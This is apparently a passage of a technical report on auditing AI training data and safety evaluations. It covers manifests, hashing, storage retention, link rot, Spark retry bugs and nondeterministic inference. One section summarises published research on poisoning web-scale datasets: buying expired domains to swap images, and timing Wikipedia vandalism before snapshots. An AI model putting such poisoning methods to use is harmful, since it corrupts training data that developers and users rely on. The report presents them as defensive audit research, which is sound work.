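Consider a pipeline that follows all these rules and handles only ten web pages, p01 to p10. The first step fetches the pages and saves them as a snapshot. The second drops every page that contains two or more terms from a blocklist, which removes p04 and p09. The third sorts the pages by ID and keeps the first of any with identical text. Pages p02 and p07 are identical, so p07 goes. The last step keeps a page if its u is below 0.5. Suppose the seven remaining pages have these values:

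| Page | p01 | p02 | p03 | p05 | p06 | p08 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Kept | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the machine crashes during the last step, after the step has written p02 and p03 to a temporary file. No file has the final name yet, so no other program can read those two pages as the finished sample. On the retry, the pipeline finds the outputs of the first three steps and skips them. The last step starts a new temporary file, computes the same values of u, writes all four pages and renames the file.

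The pipeline then writes a manifest. The hashes here are invented and shortened to eight characters:

```
dataset:          page-sample, version 1
code commit:      7f3a91c2
container image:  c41d08be

step     settings                      input     output    records
fetch    URL list 90ab12ce             the web   1e77a0d4  10
filter   terms 5d20f6b1, drop at 2     1e77a0d4  b3c95e18   8
dedupe   sort by ID, keep first        b3c95e18  4a06d7f2   7
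sample   seed 42, keep if u < 0.5      4a06d7f2  e8812c3b   4
```

An auditor with the snapshot, the term list, the code and the image can rerun the last three steps and compare the hashes of the outputs. If the final hash doesn't match, the auditor can use the intermediate hashes to find the step that went wrong. For instance, if the filter's output matches but the output of the duplicate removal doesn't, the error is in the duplicate removal, and the auditor can compare the seven or so pages directly. If only the final file had a hash, the auditor couldn't tell which of the three steps went wrong.

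Suppose the developer later deletes p01 from the snapshot at its owner's request. A rerun now gives different hashes for the first three outputs, because they all contained p01. The sample never contained it, and the other pages keep their values of u, so the final hash is still e8812c3b. The auditor can conclude that the deletion did not change the training data.

With a running generator, the same deletion would have changed most of the sample. If the generator had produced the table's seven numbers in order, then without p01, page p02 would get 0.83, p03 would get 0.12, and so on. The sample would consist of p03, p05 and p08, of which only p03 was in the original sample.

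Real pipelines have many more steps, and people run some of them by hand. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, report that developers often lose track of the ad hoc changes they made while preparing a dataset. Their library writes records in PROV-JSON, a standard format that links each run to the files it used and generated. They also plan to save the commands a developer types and any uncommitted code changes. A manifest is likely to miss commands typed by hand if only the automated steps write to it.

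### Naming outputs by their recipe

The retry skipped three steps because their outputs already existed. But an existing file might have come from older code or other settings. A common solution is to put a hash of the step's recipe in the name of its output. For step n, the recipe hash is

rₙ = H(codeₙ, imageₙ, settingsₙ, rₙ₋₁)

where rₙ₋₁ is the recipe hash of the step before. For the first step, a hash of the original input takes its place. Before running a step, the pipeline computes rₙ and looks for an output with that name. If there is one, it skips the step. Changing the filter so that a single blocklisted term is enough would change the filter's recipe hash and therefore the recipe hashes of the two steps after it. The pipeline would reuse the fetched pages and recompute the rest.

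A recipe hash can be computed before the step runs, so it contains no information about what the step produced. The hash of an output's contents can only be computed afterwards. Buck2, a tool for building software, handles this with *content based paths*. It gives each output a placeholder name while the step runs, then hashes the finished file and uses the hash in the file's permanent name.

A skipped step is therefore not evidence that a rebuild would match. The pipeline skips a step that draws a fresh random sample just as it skips a deterministic one. It would also skip a step whose stored file had been damaged or replaced by hand. An auditor who reran the pipeline on the developer's storage might see it finish in seconds without recomputing anything. To learn whether the data can be rebuilt, the auditor has to start with empty storage and compare hashes of the contents.

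Recipe hashes can also omit settings. Marin's older system named each output by a hash of all its dependencies and only those settings that the programmer had explicitly marked as versioned. The replacement, described in Marin's page on lazy artifacts, uses a readable name and a date instead of a hash. Marin made the change because altering one setting silently gave every later step a new location, and nobody could tell from the location which version of the data it held.

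The fingerprint that Marin stores with each output leaves out the hardware and the region where the computation ran. This is sensible because it avoids unnecessary work, such as retraining a model when only the chips have changed, but hardware can affect rounding and therefore the output. Marin also lets researchers adopt data made outside the pipeline, which get a name and version just as the pipeline's own outputs do.

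The older system was better for an auditor in one respect. Changing a setting marked as versioned always sent the output to a new location, so old data could not be mistaken for the result of the new settings. Under the new system, that mistake is possible unless somebody notices the warning in the log.

### Completion records in real tools

Many tools keep a list of finished work instead of using recipe hashes. DataTrove creates an empty file for every completed task and, by default, skips those tasks when a user relaunches the job. The file identifies the task only by its number. If there are N tasks, task i processes files i, i + N, i + 2N and so on, and Hugging Face warns users not to change N between launches.

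For example, suppose DataTrove splits ten files, numbered 0 to 9, among five tasks. Task 0 gets files 0 and 5, task 1 gets 1 and 6, and task 2 gets 2 and 7. These three tasks finish, the other two fail, and someone relaunches the job with four tasks. DataTrove finds completion markers for tasks 0, 1 and 2, so it runs only task 3, which now gets files 3 and 7. Every task is then marked complete, but the dataset contains file 7 twice and is missing files 4, 8 and 9.

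A list of finished work can also remain after the output is deleted. NeMo Curator keeps its list separate from the output, and NVIDIA notes that deleting the output folder doesn't reset it. The next run would skip every source on the list, so their data would be missing from the folder. A clean rebuild with either tool should start with a new folder for these records too.

DataTrove saves much of what a manifest needs. Each job writes a file with its settings and pipeline steps, as well as counts of the documents each task processed and removed. A filter can also save the documents it removes, so an auditor could check what a safety filter took out. But a sample pipeline in the documentation randomly keeps half the documents without setting a seed, so the saved settings wouldn't be enough to recover the same half.

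CuratorKIT comes closer to a full manifest. After every run, it writes one file with a hash of the configuration and the number of records at each stage, and another with SHA-256 hashes of all output files. It also saves rejected records to a separate file with the reason for each rejection, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat any unrecorded removal as a bug. The listed contents of these files don't include hashes of the input files, so an auditor would have to get those elsewhere.

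Some of the files CuratorKIT writes will differ between runs. The file of rejected records contains the time of each processing step, so its hash changes on a rerun even if the same records fail for the same reasons. An auditor should remove the times and random IDs before comparing such files.

CuratorKIT's optional index of accepted records can cause a more serious difference. Later runs reject anything too similar to a record in the index, which is useful when a developer adds new data every week. But if someone runs the pipeline twice on the same input, the second run should reject the records that the first accepted, because the index is an input that the pipeline changes. CuratorKIT has an option to reset the index, which would reproduce a first run. To reproduce the tenth run, an auditor would need the index as it stood after the ninth, or would have to rerun all ten in order.

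### Do default settings delete the old versions?

Snapshots and manifests are useless to an auditor if routine clean-up deletes the data. Several storage systems keep old versions of a dataset automatically. DVC works alongside Git and stores each version of a file under a hash of its contents. lakeFS adds Git-like branches and commits to cloud storage. Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake manage large tables made up of many files. All four can also delete old data to save on storage costs.

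Every write to an Iceberg table creates a new snapshot, and Apache Iceberg's *Maintenance* explains that snapshots accumulate until someone runs a command to expire them. Iceberg's developers recommend running this command regularly. Under the default settings in Apache Iceberg's *Configuration*, it removes every snapshot more than five days old except the latest. Iceberg also keeps any snapshot with a named reference, such as a tag, forever by default. Delta Lake's equivalent command, VACUUM, has a default limit of seven days.

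Companies that offer Iceberg as a service choose their own defaults. Amazon's S3 Tables runs the clean-up automatically, and by default it expires snapshots after 120 hours and keeps at least one, according to AWS's *Maintenance for tables*. Files that only an expired snapshot used then become unavailable, and a customer has to contact AWS support to recover them. After another ten days by default, the service deletes those files permanently, according to AWS's *Maintenance for table buckets*. A version of a training dataset can therefore be gone about 15 days after it was written, if a newer version has replaced it. Training a large model can take months, so the exact data may no longer exist when training ends.

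Other services keep old snapshots for longer. Lakekeeper's *Table Maintenance* says that its catalogue for Iceberg tables leaves automatic expiry off unless a user turns it on. Palantir raises the age limit in its Foundry platform from five days to 30. For tables that another company's catalogue manages, Snowflake's *Metadata and retention for Apache Iceberg™ tables* says that Snowflake will not delete snapshots from the customer's storage when its retention period ends. The same Iceberg table could keep its history for two weeks or indefinitely, depending on where the developer put it.

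If a user has created any tag or branch on a table in S3 Tables, automatic expiry fails and no version of the table expires. Tagging the training version therefore protects it, along with every other version. But the service reports the clean-up job as failed, and Amazon tells users to fix this by removing the tags. An engineer trying to reduce the storage bill could do so without knowing that an audit depended on one of them. Copying the training version to separate storage that nobody is allowed to change would be safer.

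S3 Tables also compacts tables by default, combining small files into larger ones. The new files hold the same rows but different bytes, and if a table has a defined sort order, the service may also rearrange the rows. File hashes in a manifest then no longer match the current version of the table, even though no record has changed. The developer can avoid a false alarm by keeping the original files or by also hashing the records in a fixed order.

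Since October 2025, AWS customers have been able to set up a CloudTrail log that records each compaction and snapshot expiry (AWS, 2025). An auditor could use the log to tell whether routine clean-up removed a missing version or someone deleted it another way, but could not recover the data from it.

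## What makes a rerun give a different training dataset?

If routine clean-up has deleted the version of a dataset that a model trained on, an auditor has to rebuild it. The rebuilt version may differ because the inputs have changed since the developer collected them, or because the computation gives different results for the same inputs. Overwriting a partition instead of appending to it solves neither problem. Sorting records, pinning software and tying random draws to records prevent many of the computational differences. When the inputs change, usually only a copy that the developer stored beforehand helps.

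### Web pages that changed or disappeared

Many public image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training on the images has to download them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that dead links make it impossible to fully reproduce LAION-5B, a list of about five billion images. Each research group therefore ends up with its own version of such a dataset, as *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) points out. That study's version of CC-12M had 9.7 million images, although the original list had about 12 million.

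*Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) found 1.12 billion valid addresses among the 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, or 81%. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a later crawl of DataComp addresses, in which 76.1% of the 372 million tried by April 2026 still worked. The two crawls covered different selections of addresses, so they don't show how fast the links are failing.

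A test on text documents went much worse. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, describe a dataset of 122 million documents from German academic websites, crawled between October 2012 and June 2025. Because European copyright law leaves it unclear whether they may publish the texts, they released the addresses and a hash of each text, along with a tool that downloads the documents and extracts the text again. In August 2026 they tried the tool on 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs. Weighted to represent the whole dataset, the results were:

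| Result | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| The source still downloads | 36% | 40% |
| The new text closely resembles the stored text | 9% | 25% |
| The new text matches the stored text exactly | 5% | 8% |

The age of the crawl made a large difference. The tool could download 19% of the web pages from the February 2013 crawl and 75% of those from the June 2025 crawl. Even after 14 months, a quarter of the pages could not be downloaded. Some of them probably still exist, because the tool skips pages that a website's current rules for automated visitors exclude.

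A page that has changed since the first crawl may not cause an error, as a missing page would. Web servers send a status code with every response, and 200 means success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) lists six kinds of useless page that can arrive with that code, including access-denied notices, tests for bots, placeholder pages on unused domains, and requests to accept cookies. A crawler that checks only the code would save a cookie request as if it were the document, so the rerun would have the right number of documents and no errors in its log.

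If a web page has changed since the original collection, only a snapshot saved at that time can reproduce the data. Idempotent design can't recover the old page, and it can even destroy a saved copy. For example, a download step that overwrites its partition would replace a good copy from two years ago with the cookie notice the site returns today.

### How attackers can change what a rerun downloads

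Most changes to web pages are innocent, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could also make them on purpose. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone else can register it. The new owner can put any image at the old addresses, and the dataset's list will still pair each address with its original caption.

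The researchers studied ten image datasets published as lists of web addresses. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record. Then they checked which expired domains were for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. With $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Domains hosting 0.1% of COYO-700M's images were already available for less than $1,000 on the day it came out, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year.

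An attack like this affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and if at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. They found more than 800 downloads in six months. (The researchers poisoned nobody's data, since their server answered every request for an image with a "not found" error.)

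They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on it misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. A similar attack got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, but ordinary changes were common. Within about five months of LAION-400M's release, 175 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed by the researchers' measure. An auditor looking for malicious changes would have to find them among these.

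As a defence, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that the download program can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets now have these hashes. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-5B already came with hashes, but they covered only the text of each image's address and caption, so they couldn't be used to detect a changed image.

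Checking each image against its original hash protects against tampering, but it also discards images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a dataset called CC3M from 2018, and compared them with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, though resizing an image or saving it in another format is enough to break the match. An auditor who requires matching hashes would therefore get a third of the dataset, while accepting every image that downloads would give them 88% of it but no protection against an attacker. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker can design an image to get past it.

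A developer can use stored hashes to confirm that a file is the original, but not to recover a lost one. Storing a copy of the images solves this, if the developer can afford to keep it and has the legal right to do so.

A snapshot can also preserve an attack. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues found that the articles are copied in a predictable order. A vandal could therefore edit an article just before it was copied. Even if a moderator undid the edit minutes later, the snapshot would still contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles this way. A rerun from that snapshot would reproduce the vandalism, and every hash would match.

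### Labels and text from people or other models

Many filters learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. If an auditor hires new people to label the same documents, some of the labels will change. Suppose three people vote on each document, and each has a 60% chance of calling a borderline document harmful. The majority will call it harmful 65% of the time, so two independent panels will disagree about it 46% of the time. On an easy document, where each person has a 95% chance of giving the expected answer, the panels will disagree 1.4% of the time.

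No pipeline can make people repeat their judgements, so the developer has to store them. It is better to save each vote and the instructions the voters received than only the majority's decision. The auditor can then see which votes were close and retrain the filter on the same examples.

Developers also use language models for this work. Hohensinner and colleagues describe research on having models label, select and filter training data, and warn that the data used to train those models is often secret too. As with rewritten documents, the developer has to save the model's answers, because a hosted model may be retired and even the same model can give a different answer on a rerun.

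A rerun can extract different text from a PDF even when the file hasn't changed. Idahl and colleagues had used a neural network to read the text from images of PDF pages. In their August 2026 test, 56% of the PDFs that downloaded were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files, but only 36% of those identical files gave the stored text again. Idahl and colleagues attribute the differences to the text recognition, which isn't deterministic.

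Very small differences could explain that result. The median PDF text in the dataset has 1,292 tokens. If the network changed one token in every 1,300 at random, only about 37% of texts that long would come out exactly the same. Most such changes would be harmless, but any one of them would change the text's hash.

Small differences can also change which documents are in the dataset. Idahl and colleagues compared the texts from different PDF files and removed 2.4 million that exactly duplicated another text. If a rerun reads one letter differently in one of two matching texts, the pipeline will keep both.

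Storing the text avoids all of these problems and costs much less than producing it again. Reading the PDFs took about 10,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips, and a rerun would take as long without producing the same text.

### Data that a model generates during its own training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts are the training data, so most of the dataset doesn't exist until training is under way. Let θₖ be the model after k updates and Dₖ the batch of scored attempts it then produces:

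Dₖ = G(θₖ, tasks, random draws)

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Dₖ)

Here G generates and scores the attempts, and U updates the model. Each batch depends on the current model, which depends on every earlier batch, so an auditor would have to repeat the whole training run to regenerate the last batch.

Small differences can also build up. Suppose a rounding difference changes one word in an early attempt. The model then continues differently and fails a task it originally solved, so the grader gives a different score and the update changes slightly. From then on, a slightly different model produces every batch. Timing can have the same effect. Many training systems generate attempts on some machines while other machines update the model, so the model version that makes an attempt depends on how fast each machine runs.

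If the model can browse the web during training, a rerun can also differ because web pages have changed. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a move to offline training environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live internet (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). If OpenAI keeps that copy unchanged, each page will be the same on a rerun. But the model may open different pages, because its own choices can vary.

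Idempotent design can stop a restart after a crash from saving the same attempts twice, but it can't make the model produce them again. To reproduce the dataset, the developer has to store every attempt with its score and the version of the model that made it. The files needn't be enormous, since a trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per token.

If the attempts are stored, an auditor can rerun the grading code and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. This can help check a claim that training didn't penalise the model's written reasoning. It doesn't show whether the developer saved all the attempts, and generating new ones wouldn't help, since they would differ anyway.

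### Near-duplicates in a different order

Even with fixed inputs, removing near-duplicates can give different results if the documents arrive in a different order. A common way to measure the similarity of two documents is to split each into overlapping five-word sequences, then divide the number of distinct sequences they share by the total number of distinct sequences across both.

Suppose a pipeline treats two documents as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8. Documents A, B and C each contain 100 different sequences. A and B share 90 of the 110 sequences found in either, so their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. B and C also share 90, so their similarity is the same. A and C share only 80, which gives 80/120, or 0.67, so they aren't near-duplicates of each other even though both are near-duplicates of B.

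The pipeline goes through the documents one by one and keeps each one unless it resembles a document already kept:

| Order of arrival | First document | Second document | Third document | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Keep A | Drop B, which resembles A | Keep C | {A, C} |
| B, A, C | Keep B | Drop A, which resembles B | Drop C, which resembles B | {B} |

If C is the only one with a hazardous paragraph, the model trains on that paragraph in one case and not in the other.

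The simplest fix is to sort the documents by a hash of their text before comparing them. If the hashes of A, B and C begin with 7c, 2e and 91, the order is always B, A, C and the result is always {B}. Another fix is to link all documents that resemble each other and keep only the document with the smallest hash in each connected group. That also gives {B} here. With other hashes it might keep only A and drop C, even though A and C don't resemble each other, so this method can discard more text than the first.

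Both fixes depend on the rerun starting from the same documents as the original run. If someone has since deleted B from the source, for legal or other reasons, neither A nor C has a near-duplicate left, and the pipeline keeps both under either fix. The new dataset then has two documents that the model never saw in place of B. Comparing it with a stored list of the documents that the pipeline originally kept would reveal the change.

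The search for similar documents can itself involve chance. A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which is too many to compare directly. A popular shortcut called MinHash applies a hash function to every five-word sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. For two documents with similarity s, the smallest results agree with probability s. The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b groups of r. It marks two documents as possible duplicates if they agree on every result in at least one group, which happens with probability

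1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 14 groups of 8 hashes, the search finds about 96% of pairs with a similarity of 0.82 and misses about 4%. A rerun with newly drawn hash functions misses different pairs, so about 8% of pairs this similar would turn up in only one of the two runs. Idahl and colleagues, who used MinHash to compare their dataset with others, caution that it can miss similar texts by chance. Reusing a saved seed for the hash functions removes this difference between runs.

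### A retry in Spark that lost 68,468 numbers

Apache Spark, an open-source program for processing large datasets on many machines, once had a bug that could change the result when a machine failed. Apache Spark's *Shuffle+Repartition on a DataFrame could lead to incorrect answers* (SPARK-23207) traces the bug to repartition, an operation that spreads rows evenly over new partitions. Spark assigned rows to the new partitions in turn, so a row's partition depended on when it arrived. If the rows came from other machines, their order could change on a retry.

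Suppose Spark assigns four rows alternately to two partitions. The rows arrive in the order a, b, c, d, so the first partition gets a and c, and the second gets b and d. The next step finishes processing the first partition, but a machine fails before the step reads the second. Spark repeats the repartition, and now the rows arrive in the order b, a, d, c, so the second partition gets a and c. Spark doesn't repeat the finished work on the first partition, so the final dataset contains a and c twice and is missing b and d. It still has four rows, so a row count would not reveal the error.

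A test in an Apache Spark bug report puts a million distinct numbers through two repartitions, kills the program's processes partway, and counts how many distinct numbers come out. The count was 931,532, so 68,468 numbers had disappeared.

An idempotent final step wouldn't have helped, because it could overwrite its partition correctly every time and still write the wrong rows. If a developer had trained a model on those rows, an auditor's rerun without a machine failure would produce the complete dataset instead of the one used for training.

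Spark's developers fixed the bug by sorting the rows on each machine before distributing them. That fix didn't work for RDDs, an older way of handling data in Spark, and Apache Spark's *Shuffle+Repartition on an RDD could lead to incorrect answers* lists versions from 1.6.0 to 2.3.0 as affected. Fan and Jiang (2018) instead made Spark repeat all the work that came after a repartition whenever it had to repeat the repartition itself. If Spark couldn't yet undo the finished work, they made the job fail. A failed job is a nuisance for engineers, but it is better for an auditor than a dataset that has silently lost rows.

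Sorting also fails if the rows themselves change on a retry. An Apache Spark report describes a similar bug in which an earlier step uses random numbers, so repeating the step produces slightly different rows and the sort puts them in a different order. Another report, for versions 3.1.1 and 3.2.1, lists wrong results from using a random function in the repartition itself. Engineers at the advertising company Taboola had a similar problem with Spark 3.1, after the official fix for SPARK-23207. Taboola's *chasing ghosts* reports that every data alert they investigated coincided with a failure to fetch rows from another machine.

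Better design can prevent these errors. If a hash of each record's ID determines its partition, the order of arrival doesn't matter. Random draws tied to the record also stay the same on a retry. Saving the rows before the repartition works too, because a retry then reads the same rows.

### Hash seeds and software versions

Programmers who try to tie decisions to records can still choose the wrong hash function. In Python, a language common in AI pipelines, the built-in hash of a piece of text depends on a random seed that by default changes every time the program starts. (The seed makes it harder for attackers to slow a program down with specially chosen inputs.)

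Suppose a step puts a document in the test set if Python's built-in hash of its address is divisible by ten. By default, Python picks a new random seed for this hash each time it starts, so the next run puts a different tenth of the documents in the test set, and about 90% of the original test documents end up in the training data. A quick check won't reveal the problem, because calling the function twice in the same program gives the same answer. A job that starts several Python processes can even have several seeds at once, so two copies of the same document might go to opposite sides of the split. Using SHA-256 or setting Python's hash seed to a fixed value prevents this.

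Changes to software libraries can affect far more documents. Idahl and colleagues extracted the text of web pages with version 2.0.0 of the Trafilatura library, using settings that leave out comments and favour clean text over complete text. They kept only pages with more than 300 characters of extracted text. Failed extraction and this limit together removed 58% of the 1.88 billion stored pages. If another version of the library extracts 295 characters from a page instead of 305, the page drops out of the dataset. Each document's ID is a hash of its extracted text, so one extra space changes the ID.

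Changing a program's settings can alter a dataset as much as changing its version. Two public datasets that Idahl and colleagues used for comparison, FineWeb2 and FinePDFs, both use a program that estimates how likely a document is to be in German. FineWeb2 requires a confidence of 0.82, while FinePDFs requires about 0.4. An auditor who knows only that a developer "kept the German documents" can't tell which documents to keep in a rerun.

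A new version of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before training, can change the dataset even if the source text stays the same. Many pipelines join the tokens of all documents and cut them into blocks of equal length, so one extra token near the start shifts every later block. If the developer stops adding documents at a fixed number of tokens, the tokenizer also affects how many documents fit. For example, if 410 million documents just fill the limit, a new tokenizer that produces 1% more tokens from the same text would leave out about 4 million of them.

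Pinning the software versions and saving the settings prevent these differences, as long as the old versions still run. If they don't, the auditor needs the stored output.

### Scores close to a filter's cutoff

The rounding differences described earlier matter to a filter only when a document's score is very close to the cutoff. Let N be the number of documents and ε the largest difference that rounding makes to a score. Let g be the density of scores at the cutoff, so that a narrow range of scores of width w contains about gw of all documents. A document can switch sides if its score is within ε of the cutoff. That range is 2ε wide, so the number of documents that can switch is about

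2εgN

With ε = 10⁻⁶, g = 0.5 and N = 10⁹, this is about 1,000 documents. Fewer will switch, because most rounding differences are smaller than ε or move the score away from the cutoff.

The density varies a lot between filters. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, 2.94% of the annealing documents scored between the two thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.5, which is an average density of 0.06. If g is 0.06, about 120 documents in a billion could switch. The density at 0.0105 itself is probably higher, since classifiers tend to give most harmless documents scores near zero.

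The size of the rounding difference, ε, can matter even more. Developers often run classifiers with 16-bit numbers to save time, but these are much less precise. If ε is 10⁻³ and g is 0.5, a million out of a billion documents can switch.

Rounding all scores to three decimal places only moves the boundary. If the filter keeps documents with a rounded score of at most 0.600, the real boundary is 0.6005, and documents near that value can switch between kept and removed instead.

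Overwriting the partition doesn't help either, since a rerun on another machine will write its own result. Arithmetic that always adds numbers in the same order, as in the library from *Verde*, fixes the problem, but only if the developer uses it in the original run. Storing the filter's decisions is easier and takes one bit per document, or 125 megabytes for a billion documents.

An auditor can then rerun the classifier and look only at the documents where the new decision differs from the stored one. If those documents all score within ε of the cutoff, rounding is enough to explain the differences. Rounding would not explain why the developer kept a document that scores 0.9 when the filter was supposed to drop everything above 0.6.

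## Can a safety evaluation be rerun to the same result?

An auditor who repeats a safety evaluation should expect some different answers, even with a complete record of the developer's settings. As in reinforcement learning, a rounding difference can change one word of a model's answer and everything after it. Rounding can also push a few documents across a filter's cutoff, but a developer can deal with that by storing the filter's decisions. In an evaluation, different answers are acceptable for many claims, as long as the overall rates agree.

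### What has to stay fixed

Some evaluations ask a model questions. Others test an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) writes the score on item i in run t as

EvalScoreᵢ(t) = f(Taskᵢ, Agent, Env, Scorer)

The agent includes the model and its tools, Env is the environment it acts on, and the scorer turns the result into a number. If all of these stayed the same and behaved deterministically, every run would give the same score. Keeping them the same takes a long list of records:

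| Part | What to record | Why a rerun might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The exact items, including any the developer skipped | The test's maintainers have corrected some items |
| Prompt template | The full text around each item | Someone has reworded the instructions |
| Tools | Their versions, and copies of any web pages they return | A search tool finds new pages |
| Container | The hash of its image | An update has changed the installed software |
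| Time and memory limits | The limits, and what happens when an agent exceeds them | The auditor's machines have more memory |
| Model version | A dated version, the provider and the number format | The provider has replaced the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and maximum length | A default value has changed |
| Judge model | Its version, instructions and verdicts | The provider has retired it |

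Even the list of test items needs checking. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, but OpenAI ran only 477 of them when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems, or 70%, would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full test, depending on how it did on the other 23.

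Public tests also change. In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, released a version with 28 changed tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that pass rates rose most on tasks where earlier failures came from drift, unsuitable resource limits or badly specified instructions. An auditor who used the new version to check an old score could get a higher score from the same model.

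### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should stay the same.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's simultaneous additions finish is mostly not why reruns differ, although that is the popular explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time, and the programs that compute a language model's answers normally add in an order that doesn't depend on which core finishes first.

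A rerun can give different answers mainly because the server's load varies. A server processes requests from many users in one batch because this is faster. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the parts at the end. The two methods group the numbers differently, so they round differently. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same requests at the same moments, but users can't control what other people send.

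A tiny rounding difference usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally likely. A long answer has many such near-ties.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

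Thinking Machines then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that they always add the numbers for each request in the same order, which makes the software batch-invariant. For example, ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250, or into a different number of blocks if more cores are free. The new version always uses blocks of 256 tokens, with the last 232 in a shorter block. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

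The fix made the software slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

### What serving software offers now

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, have since added modes of this kind. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta and works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The page lists the models on which the developers have tested it, all of them downloadable. An evaluator who wants random sampling can also set a seed, and the same random choices should then come back on every run. SGLang's developers sent several test prompts 50 times each. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs per prompt in the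 normal mode and exactly one in the deterministic mode.

In an outside test, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026, *Vosti*) checked whether vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode reproduce a model's raw scores for possible next tokens bit for bit. With a small Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode also passed with one of its two attention programs, but with the other, the scores from generating a text token by token matched those from reading the finished text in one go in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With Gemma 3, every setup of either mode had mismatches in every type of test. (vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3.) Many of these mismatches would leave the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't regard them all as bugs. Still, an auditor who needs exact results should test the mode on the model in question before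 relying on it. The researchers' own program, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved much of its design correct by computer.

Speed is the other obstacle. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations cut the amount of text a server can produce by up to 74%. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second. Adding one deterministic request forced the whole batch onto the slower software, cutting the total to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why companies mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

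The slowdown from deterministic serving is shrinking, however. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Detent, which lets the server keep most of its fast programs, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. An auditor with a copy of the model can accept that slowdown for an evaluation. A customer who reaches the model over the internet usually can't turn these modes on, because they are server settings.

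Xin and colleagues also measured what happens without such a mode. They gave a Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero, at three levels of server load. The wording of the response changed on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. But the share of correct answers varied only between 93.7% and 94.0%, because the changes mostly cancelled out.

### Small differences grow in agent tests

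An agent's early choices determine what it sees next, so one changed word can lead to a different result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures, 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. At that setting, one agent solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

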